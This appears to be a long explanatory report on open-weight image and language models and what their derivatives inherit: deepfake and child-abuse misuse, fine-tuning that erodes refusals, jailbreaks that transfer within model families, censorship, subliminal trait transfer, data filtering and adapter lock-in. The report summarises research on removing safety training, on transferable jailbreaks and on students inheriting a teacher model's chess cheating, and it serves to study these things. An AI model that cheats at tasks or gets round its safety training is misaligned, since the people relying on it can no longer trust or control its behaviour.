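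The sample probably misses many deepfake models built on Stable Diffusion, so these numbers are weak evidence that deepfakes are more of a problem for Flux. The researchers included a model only if its name contained "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD", and uploaders had less reason to name the base when almost everyone was using Stable Diffusion. The sample includes only 1,884 deepfake models from Civitai, compared with more than 34,000 under the site's "Celebrity" tag. People uploaded almost 2,400 new celebrity models in December 2024. Even if they had uploaded that many every month since Flux's release, about 22,000 of the tagged models would be older than Flux, and most of those were probably built on Stable Diffusion.

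Deepfake makers moved quickly to Flux, which shows that they were not tied to Stable Diffusion. A deepfake adapter supplies a person's likeness, and its maker can retrain it for a better model. Someone who wants a sexual image also needs a base model that can depict nudity, or a derivative that has regained that ability, so the first developer's choice of training data still matters. Leaving nudity out of the training data does not prevent other deepfakes, such as a fake picture of someone at a crime scene.

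### Child abuse imagery made with open models

Hosting sites give only a partial view of how people use open models to make images of child abuse, because offenders usually share such material in private. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of children. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for abuse imagery and removing between five and ten models a month. Wagner and Cetinic found that, among the popular adapters whose training captions they could read, about 5.6% included tags that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors. But many builders use automatic labeling software based on the vocabulary of an anime website, so a tag does not prove what the builder intended.

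The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts said offenders appeared to be fine-tuning freely available models on real abuse material. This is strong evidence that open-weight models are being misused, but it is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion in particular. The increase was in video, which requires newer models, and offenders who train on abuse material can give a model abilities that its developer had filtered out.

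### If the first release had been filtered

The best argument that filtering the first release would have made a large difference is that builders had no comparable open model to use instead in August 2022. When version 2.0 came out that November, they could reject it and keep using version 1.5. If the first release had been filtered, builders would have had to start from it, and they would have made their adapters, guides and merges for a model that was worse at generating nudity. Anyone who wanted explicit images would have needed to find suitable pictures and train the model on them. The developers could also have relaxed the filter later, but they could never recall the unfiltered weights.

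On this view, the largest benefit would have been in preventing images of child abuse. A model that has learned little about sexual content lacks part of what it needs to produce them, and many people who might use that ability if a model already had it would not go to the trouble of training it in.

The opposing view is that people wanted explicit images and would soon have had a model that made them, even if the first release had been filtered. Unstable Diffusion was planning a replacement within days of version 2.0's release, and builders added nudity back to SDXL. On Civitai, the share of images rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, even though Stability AI's newer models were less likely to produce sexual content. A filtered first release might also have been less popular, allowing an unfiltered rival to become the default. If Friedrich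 and colleagues' results apply to Stable Diffusion, ordinary fine-tuning would have removed much of the protection from its derivatives.

Runway, one of the organizations behind Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022 while Stability AI was holding it back to work on safeguards. Stability AI's caution didn't prevent the release because Runway already had unfiltered weights to publish. If the original training had used filtered data, someone would have had to repeat much of it with the explicit images included to produce such weights.

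Training version 1 took 150,000 processor-hours, according to the model card. Few hobbyists could have paid for that in 2022, but a startup could have. Filtering the first release would therefore probably have delayed a good unfiltered model by months rather than years. During those months, it would have reduced casual misuse but done much less to stop people willing to train a model themselves.

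## Refusals, biases and weaknesses inherited by language models

Refusal training changes a language model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. Unlike Stable Diffusion's safety checker, these refusals therefore reach everyone who downloads the model. A derivative starts with its parent's refusals, biases and weaknesses. Later training can reduce any of them, often without the developer noticing.

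### Why some behavior survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning directly trains only what its examples cover, so a model that learns to summarize medical notes normally keeps its ability to write French. But a network uses the same weights for many purposes, so an adjustment that improves medical summaries also slightly changes the model's other responses. The training does not correct side effects that never show up in the examples.

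Fine-tuning is especially likely to weaken refusals, because most fine-tuning data consists of requests followed by helpful answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to avoid harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the damage depends on whether new examples replace refusals with answers, since a model that learns to refuse less in one area may refuse less in others. Few ordinary examples replace refusals, which may be why ordinary data did only modest damage in the paper's tests of Llama 3 and Qwen3 chat models.

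### Raw models and chat models

Developers often release a language model in two versions, a raw version with only general training and a chat version also trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them. A model built on the raw version starts without refusal training. The first LLaMA was a raw model, so Alpaca and Vicuna, which were built on it, inherited no refusals. Any refusals they made probably came from the examples their developers added, such as the ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna.

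In *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), the raw version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.5 points lower for safety than the chat version, on a 100-point scale, when tested on five public sets of harmful requests and attacks. Anyone who compares an unsafe derivative with the chat version should therefore check which version it was built from. Otherwise, they may blame fine-tuning for removing refusals that the starting model never had.

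A chat model may have few refusals to pass on. According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 refused only 16% to 18% of a standard set of harmful prompts.

### How much ordinary training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues made the best-known early measurements in 2023. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's recommended settings for one pass through Alpaca's harmless instructions and answers, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the resulting model's answers. The share with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly's examples raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%.

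OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same problem, with its harmfulness rate rising from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca's data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. When the data included 250 examples of safe responses to harmful requests, the rate rose only to 21.8%, but using 1,000 worked no better. For Llama 2, the damage was generally greater when Qi and colleagues made larger adjustments at each training step or used fewer examples per step.

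Refusals remain fragile in newer models, although estimates of the damage vary widely:

- *SafeGene* (2026) reports averages for five model families that the researchers fine-tuned for four tasks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.
- *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a much larger effect from only 100 Alpaca examples, after which 75.4% of harmful requests to a Llama 3 chat model succeeded. Two specially aligned versions went from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6%. Qwen2.5 showed the same trend.
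- *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes substantial losses in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models after training on grade-school math problems, though openly harmful data did more damage.

Some of this variation comes from the training method. The 75.4% result came from full fine-tuning, whereas the math experiment used adapters. Chance also matters, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores varied across five models fine-tuned in similar ways on the same data.

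The choice of measure also affects how harmful a model appears. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts with a detector of explicit refusals and a classifier of unsafe content. The two disagreed on about 11% of the responses. In most of those cases, the model neither explicitly refused nor produced unsafe content. A study that counts every response without an explicit refusal as harmful will therefore overstate the danger.

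### Fine-tunes that people have published

Models that researchers fine-tune for an experiment may differ from the ones people share, so Han and Takahashi tested a selection of published models from Hugging Face. Models in the Llama 3.2 1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than the chat version. But one of the eight models in that average was the raw version, from which the chat version was derived. The other seven lost an average of 3.1 points, with a median loss of 2.0. One of them lost 14.2 points, while another, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points higher than the chat version. A smaller group of Qwen3 1.7B models showed no average loss of safety.

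These results are milder than most of the laboratory figures, but they come from a few small models that Han and Takahashi chose partly for their detailed descriptions. Builders who document their work may be more careful about safety. Some people deliberately remove refusals and publish the results, and the sample includes an example.

Medical fine-tuning does not have to make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several published medical fine-tunes with their parents. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their parents, but UltraMedical was consistently safer.

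When a model is fine-tuned for a particular area, general safety tests can miss losses of its parent's safety training in that area. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only 4 points. But when testers tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, it refused none of their requests, and 96% of its responses justified decisions with characteristics such as sex or religion.

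### Weaknesses shared by a family

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak that works on a base model may also work on models built from that base, including those whose weights are private.

*One Leak Away* (2025) developed adversarial prompts on several pretrained models and tested them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. Many of the prompts worked on the descendants. The paper attributes this to the similarity between a parent's internal representations and those of its fine-tunes. A jailbreak depends on how the model represents a request internally, and brief training on other tasks changes that representation only slightly.

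A company can therefore inherit a vulnerability from a popular base even if it keeps its own model secret. Attackers also have more reason to study such a base, because the same work may help them against many products. Defenders could also benefit if somebody finds the weakness first and warns everyone who used that base, but it is difficult to know whom to warn when companies do not disclose their base models.

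### Political censorship

Chinese developers train their models under rules about political content, and builders around the world now use Qwen and DeepSeek models as bases. Models built on them do not inherit all of the censorship people notice in the originals. DeepSeek's own service, for example, refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the official line. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes what DeepSeek's R1 model learned in training from what its operator adds. Some of the behavior is in the weights, and some comes from filters that a person who downloads R1 does not get.

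Outright blocking is a poor measure of censorship. DeepSeek returned an error or an empty response for only 12 of the 646 politically sensitive topics in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). Much more often, it answered but left out words related to facts, transparency and government, or framed the subject in the Chinese state's terms. A model derived from DeepSeek could answer every question and still have inherited this slant.

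The main evidence about derivatives comes from smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. These could acquire censorship from R1's answers as well as from their base model's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) reports only limited censorship in them, but *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* cites an earlier study that found much more in the Qwen-based versions than in DeepSeek itself. The findings may differ because the studies used different questions or definitions of censorship.

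*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports results for two related models on the same tests. Qwen3-8B refused 9.5% of one set of political questions and 13.2% of another. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of DeepSeek's smaller models, refused 4.3% and 6.4%. It also complied with 58% of harmful requests, compared with 26% for Qwen3-8B. Its lower refusal rates on both political questions and harmful requests are consistent with later training having weakened refusals in general. However, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was built on an older Qwen model, so these figures do not compare a model with the one it was built on.

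Models inherit censorship in the weights by default, but developers can deliberately reduce it with further training. Researchers have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, which reduced its political refusals while preserving its reasoning ability. To find out how much censorship normally survives fine-tuning, researchers could put the same political questions to a Qwen chat model and a large sample of its published fine-tunes.

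### Social bias

There is less evidence about whether derivatives inherit social bias. The closest evidence is *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models. The models often refused harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups, but protected disabled people much less well against abusive requests. Llama models generally refused too much, while Qwen and DeepSeek models complied with more harmful requests. These tendencies were stable within each family across sizes and generations.

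That stability need not come from inherited weights. A developer that trains each generation from scratch, but uses similar data and gives human raters similar instructions, would get similar behavior each time. Al Hasan and Biswas point to the developers' goals in later training as a likely cause. Outsiders who fine-tune a Llama model do not repeat Meta's training, so their models could be less consistent.

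Some of a derivative's biases come from its own training rather than from its parent. At least some of the credit-risk assistant's bias probably came from the 1,035 loan decisions, because its builders trained it to imitate them. To separate the two sources, a researcher would have to test the parent on the same loan applications.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can influence another without passing on any weights, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a "teacher" model receives instructions to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that isn't purely numbers in the right format, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask it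 to name its favorite animal. The student often names the teacher's favorite, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

Cloud's group found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base, but not when, for example, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher got its preference through a small change *d* to the shared base's weights. On the number prompts, its outputs then differ from the student's by approximately *Jd*, where *J* is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

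*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying each entry of this change by the matching entry of *d* and adding the products gives

*η* |*Jd*|²,

which cannot be negative. Learning the teacher's numbers thus moves the student's weights toward the teacher's overall, or leaves them where they were. That includes the weights behind the teacher's love of cats. If the student has a different base, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way, and there is no such guarantee. The calculation also does not show how strongly any particular trait will transfer.

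A student model can inherit a teacher's preference even from number sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Nief and colleagues had concluded from a similar contrast that the effect was specific to adapters. But Feng and colleagues also got stronger transfer from larger adapters by penalizing large weight changes or adding more data, so the cause seems to be any constraint on how freely the student can fit the numbers. Adapters still matter here because they are a common way to build on open models.

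Subliminal learning can also depend heavily on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the conversation opened with the standard instructions used in training. Without those instructions, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

More complicated behavior can pass between models in this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, worked with teachers and students that shared a Qwen base:

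- They trained a teacher to count letters accurately and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher's was 95.2%.
- They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its number sequences, a student did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names or no names.
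- They steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In every case, the student showed less of the behavior than the teacher did. Two of the three results required giving the student the probabilities the teacher assigned to many possible next words or numbers, which carry more information than the text alone. A separate version of the French experiment used only text, but needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

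A shared base strengthens subliminal learning but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training histories are public. They compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students that had learned from neutral number sequences:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
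|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

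The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. Some of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues scrambled the teacher's sequences but kept the number frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the gain. The OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so much of their signal must have been in the arrangement of the numbers.

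A shared base gave no consistent advantage when the student instead wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Those probabilities cover animal names even when none appears in the text, so they give the student more direct information. In a variant of this training, excluding the animal names greatly reduced the transfer.

Builders of open models often use one model to write training data for another. If both descend from Qwen, the data could pass on a trait that no filter or human reader would notice. A dominant base model makes such shared ancestry more likely. The two models may not need to be identical, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a recognizable signal between two versions of OLMo 3, but not between model families. However, most of the experiments involve invented preferences in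 small models, and they do not show that any published model has acquired a trait this way.

### Whether safety fades while flaws persist

*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers some support for the view that derivatives lose their parent's safety and keep its flaws. The 100 examples that badly damaged refusals had much less effect on two other things the models had learned, answering science questions and recalling news articles.

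The published Llama fine-tunes do not fit this pattern. With the raw version again excluded, they scored about 9 points lower than the chat model on knowledge and reasoning and 3.1 points lower on safety. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the fine-tunes clearly lost knowledge and reasoning ability as well as safety. UltraMedical became safer, though, and R1 lost some of its censorship when researchers trained it to answer political questions.

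A better explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning weakens all refusals, whether of political questions or harmful ones, because most of its training examples reward answering. It has much less effect on the model's knowledge and internal representations of requests, which are the source of shared jailbreaks. If this is right, a developer who wants a safeguard to carry over to derivative models should not rely on training the original model to withhold information it has learned.

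### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing dangerous knowledge from the text a language model learns from. They used less sensitive biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), some on all the text and others on a filtered version.

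The filter searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded documents that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection. For the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues used a milder version that passed such documents to a classifier and kept the ones labeled harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

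A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted relearning it for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

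In another test, more relevant to ordinary derivatives, they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, as a builder with no interest in weapons might. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. A builder can remove that kind of safeguard by accident, but is unlikely to restore missing knowledge without training on the relevant material.

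The 305 million tokens of training that the filtering withstood are a small amount, about 1/1,800 of the original training text. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two data-center processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. They note that the stand-in collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

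Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models could still find the answer in a passage that contained it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied passages. The models were weaker than others of their size and had no chat training, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the most capable open models.

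Later work has looked for ways to make removed knowledge harder to relearn. *DETER* (2026) describes small models trained on filtered text while a second part of the training discouraged them from learning medicine, a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The combination made medical text harder to learn later and reduced general ability less than discouragement alone did.

Removing text from the training data seems to keep models from learning specialized facts, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise information found in only a few documents, while a model can be abusive without special knowledge. Filtering can also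 make refusals harder to teach. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained on data from which whole medical documents had been removed had trouble learning to refuse only medical questions and refused ordinary requests too. Removing individual tokens instead avoided most of this problem.

Filtering protects derivatives only if builders choose the filtered model as their base. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 missed the images it could no longer generate. Most builders would not need specialized knowledge of dangerous biology, so they would have less reason to avoid a language model that lacked it.

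## Architectures, adapters and tools built around the default model

People who build on a default base model also make add-ons and software for it. Some of these work with only one set of weights, which gives their users a reason to stay with that model. Others work with any model of a similar design, which makes the next default easier to adopt. Much of what people built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tied to its weights, but the best-known program written for LLaMA now mostly runs models not derived from LLaMA.

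### How an adapter fits its base

A neural network keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers, and each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by one or more of them. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* untouched and adds a correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The rank *r* is usually small, so *B* and *A* together have fewer entries than *W*.

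A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, or one for every 256 weights in the matrix. These sizes are common, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same width and rank as its example. The low rank limits what the builder can change, because a rank-8 correction can only add a mixture of the eight columns of *B* to the layer's output, whatever the input. Hu and colleagues found that this limit hardly mattered, and that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices were 12,288 wide.

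Training starts with *B* set to zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. After training, software can run the adapter alongside the base or add *BA* to *W*, in which case the model runs as fast as the base alone. It can later subtract *BA* and add a different adapter's correction.

An adapter works only if *BA* and *W* have the same shape. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder turns each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers, and some of the matrices in the image network read that list. The list has 768 numbers in versions 1.4 and 1.5, 1,024 in versions 2.0 and 2.1, and 2,048 in SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). At rank 8, the *A* matrix for one of those matrices is 8 by 768 in an adapter for version 1.5, but would have to be 8 by 1,024 for version 2.1. If a user loads the version 1.5 adapter into version 2.1, the sum *W* + *BA* is undefined and the software reports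 an error.

Even when the shapes match, an adapter made for one network can fail on another. Suppose one network has a layer that outputs two numbers, the first for how red an object is and the second for how round. Another network might have the same two numbers in the opposite order and work equally well, because its later layers were trained with that order. An adapter that makes things redder in the first network would make them rounder in the second. Separately trained networks differ in much more complicated ways, so the adapter would load without an error but degrade the image.

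An adapter trained on a base model often works on that model's fine-tunes, because they start from the same weights and usually stay close to them. If fine-tuning changed a weight matrix *W* by *D*, adding the adapter's update *BA* gives *W* + *D* + *BA*, and the two changes often combine well enough. For example, an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on most models fine-tuned from it, and on quantized copies, where *D* is only rounding error. Adapters work less well as *D* grows. Pony Diffusion descends from SDXL, but its makers retrained it so heavily that adapters for one often give poor results with the other, and Civitai lists it as a separate base.

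### What held people to Stable Diffusion 1.5

Before Stable Diffusion, image generators of its type accounted for less than 1% of downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that their share rose to 20% within a year, as volunteers built libraries of artistic styles for the new model. Many of the early contributions were textual inversions, which are even smaller than LoRA adapters. A textual inversion adds one or more invented words to the text encoder's vocabulary, each standing for a style or an object. For version 1.5, each of these words is a list of 768 numbers, so it doesn't work with an encoder that uses lists of 1,024. LoRA adapters later became the usual choice, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of good ones publicly available on Civitai and Hugging Face.

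People who download adapters face a different obstacle to switching base models than the people who made them. They cannot retrain an adapter for a new base, because the file doesn't contain the training images. A user with twenty adapters by twenty different makers has to wait for each maker to retrain theirs, and some will have lost interest.

ControlNet made it even harder to switch away from the default model. Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford introduced it in February 2023 because text prompts are a clumsy way to specify exactly how a figure should stand or where a wall should go. With ControlNet, the user also supplies a guide that the model follows, such as a line drawing, a stick figure or a depth map.

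It works by freezing the base model and making a trainable copy of the part of the image network that analyzes the picture. The copy learns to read the guide and passes what it finds back to the original. For a single block of the network, the calculation is

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *Z*₂(*F*′(*x* + *Z*₁(*c*))),

where *F* is the frozen block, *F*′ is the copy, *x* is the block's normal input and *c* is the guide converted to numbers. *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are small connecting layers whose weights start at zero. The added term is therefore zero when training begins and *y* equals *F*(*x*), just as a LoRA adapter has no effect while *B* is zero.

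Since *F*′ begins as a copy of *F*, a ControlNet is tied to its base even more closely than an ordinary adapter. One made for version 1.5 has layers that take lists of 768 numbers as input, so it fails with version 2.1. SDXL's image network also has three levels of resolution instead of the older versions' four, so some of the old ControlNet's outputs have no matching level. By April 2023, Zhang had published fourteen ControlNets for version 1.5. They also worked on its fine-tunes without further training.

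Zhang's group trained a depth ControlNet for Stable Diffusion version 2 in five days on a single gaming card. Stability AI had trained its own depth model for version 2 on a cluster of data-center processors, yet people who compared pictures from the two models could hardly tell them apart. A determined hobbyist could therefore have moved any one tool to version 2. But few people did so because few others were using version 2, and the small selection of tools then gave newcomers another reason to choose version 1.5.

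Some of these add-ons rivaled the models of large companies in downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. In their count, Zhang's account received 4.7% of all downloads since 2020, and Meta's research account received 4.6%. This does not mean that more people chose Zhang's models than Meta's, because Zhang's total includes ControlNets and also helper files, which software often downloads automatically.

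### The programs people used

Most hobbyists first used Stable Diffusion through a free program usually known by its developer's pseudonym, AUTOMATIC1111. It appeared in August 2022 and put the model's settings in a web page, so users didn't have to write code. Other programmers could add features as extensions, and ControlNet soon became one of them.

The program did not tie users to version 1.5, since it added support for version 2.0 soon after that model's release and for SDXL in the summer of 2023. Whether an extension still worked with a new model depended on what it connected to. ADetailer detects faces and hands in a finished picture and has the base model redraw them. Its detector uses only the picture, so it works regardless of which model produced it. ADetailer's detection files are tied for first among individual models in the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, with 2.9%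 of downloads. ControlNet, however, connects to the inside of the image network, so developers had to retrain it for each new architecture.

Users were also willing to switch from a popular program to get a better model. When Flux came out in August 2024, the rival program ComfyUI could run it immediately and AUTOMATIC1111's popular program could not. ComfyUI represents each step of making a picture as a box that the user connects to other boxes, and people share whole diagrams of these connections. Many users learned this quite different interface to use Flux.

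People who kept using version 1.5 in 2023 instead of moving to version 2.1 may not have been giving up a better model. Podell and colleagues, who worked at Stability AI, asked people to choose their favorite picture from four options. SDXL won 36.9% of the choices on its own and 48.4% with a second model that refines details, while version 1.5 won 7.9% and version 2.1 won 6.7%. On this evidence, users did not see version 2.1 as an improvement over 1.5, which is enough to explain why they passed it over, even without lock-in.

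SDXL was clearly better in that test, but it also needed more computing resources to run. Its image network has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 860 million in version 1.5. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 5.2 gigabytes instead of 1.7, not counting the text encoders or working memory. Podell and colleagues acknowledged that loading the refining model as well made SDXL less accessible. Some people stayed with version 1.5 because of their adapters and others because of their graphics cards, but download totals don't show how many were in each group.

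SDXL also brought back the OpenAI text encoder from version 1, which users of version 2.0 had missed. It uses this encoder alongside a new one and joins their outputs end to end, producing lists of 2,048 numbers. Whatever Stability AI's reasons, this let users keep more of what they had learned about writing prompts, but it did not make their old adapters compatible with SDXL.

Programs built around Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept it in circulation long after its release. Runway deleted its original copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, and other people uploaded replacements. Longpre and colleagues found that two of these received 3.5% of downloads from newly created repositories over the following year, while DeepSeek-R1, the most popular new model, received 2.8%. Automated downloads probably inflate the figure for version 1.5, but they also show how much software was still set up to download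 it.

### Moving an adapter to a new base

Researchers have tried several ways to make adapters built for an old base model work with a new one. X-Adapter, which a group from the National University of Singapore and Tencent published in late 2023, runs the old model alongside the new one. The old adapter attaches to a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a trained set of connecting layers translates that model's internal signals into guidance for SDXL. Old adapters and ControlNets then work without retraining, but the user needs enough memory for both models, so the method doesn't help people who stayed with version 1.5 because they had a small graphics card.

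Trans-LoRA, from researchers at MIT and IBM, takes the opposite approach for language models by making a new adapter. The old base and its adapter answer a large number of artificial questions, and a filter keeps the questions that most resemble the adapter's original training data. Training the new base on the answers produces the new adapter. In the group's tests, the new adapters usually did at least as well as the old ones, so losing the original data need not prevent a transfer. But the method trains one model on another's output, so conditions such as Llama 3.1's naming rule can apply to the result.

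A third method, LoRA-X from Qualcomm, transfers an adapter to a new model without further training. It restricts the adapter to the main directions in which the base model's matrices act, then expresses the same correction in terms of the new model's directions. This works only in layers where the two models are similar enough. The adapter must also have been trained with the restriction from the start, so the method can't be used on the many thousands of adapters that already exist.

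These methods do not seem to have changed what hobbyists do. When SDXL and then Flux became popular, people mostly trained new adapters for them. This makes sense because training an adapter from a few dozen pictures takes little compute, and the result suits the new model better than a translated adapter would.

### What LLaMA's design consists of

LLaMA's design was more influential than any collection of adapters for it. Like nearly all language models since 2018, LLaMA is a transformer, a network in which each layer first lets every word draw on earlier words (attention) and then processes each word separately (the feed-forward step). Touvron and colleagues changed three parts of the standard transformer, using methods others had already published.

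RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed it in 2019 as a simpler form of an existing method. It divides each number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list:

*x*ᵢ → *g*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / √((*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²) / *n*),

where each *g*ᵢ is a learned weight. With every *g*ᵢ equal to 1, the list (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). The older method also subtracts the average first, a step that turned out to be unnecessary.

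SwiGLU is a form of the feed-forward step that Noam Shazeer of Google described in 2020. An ordinary feed-forward step multiplies its input by one matrix, bends the results with a simple function, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

*W*₂(*s*(*W*₁*x*) ⊙ *W*₃*x*).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and *s* is a smooth function that reduces negative numbers almost to zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The first matrix therefore controls how much of the third matrix's output is kept.

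LLaMA's feed-forward step uses three matrices instead of the usual two, so its developers made each one narrower to keep the model from growing. In the smallest LLaMA, the usual design would have had two matrices of 4,096 by 16,384, for 134 million weights per layer. LLaMA has three of 4,096 by 11,008, for 135 million. The width of 11,008 is two-thirds of 16,384, rounded up to a multiple of 256. Shazeer had tested several three-matrix variants and found that they worked better, but offered no explanation.

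In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced rotary position embeddings, which record word order. When two words interact in an attention layer, the model compares a list of numbers from each. The rotary method treats these lists as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position. If one pair turns 10 degrees per position, it turns 30 degrees for a word at position 3 and 50 degrees for a word at position 5, a difference of 20 degrees. The difference is also 20 degrees for words at positions 103 and 105. The comparison therefore depends on the distance between the words, not on where they are in the text.

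### Which later models kept it

Most of the important open model families that followed LLaMA use the same parts, with changes elsewhere:

| Model | RMSNorm | SwiGLU | Rotary positions | Main departure from LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attention needs less memory and, in each layer, reaches back a limited distance |
| Gemma (2024) | Yes | A close relative | Yes | Much larger vocabulary |
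| OLMo 2 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normalizes after each step instead of before it |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for part of each list | Compressed attention memory, and many alternative feed-forward networks per layer |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra normalization inside attention |

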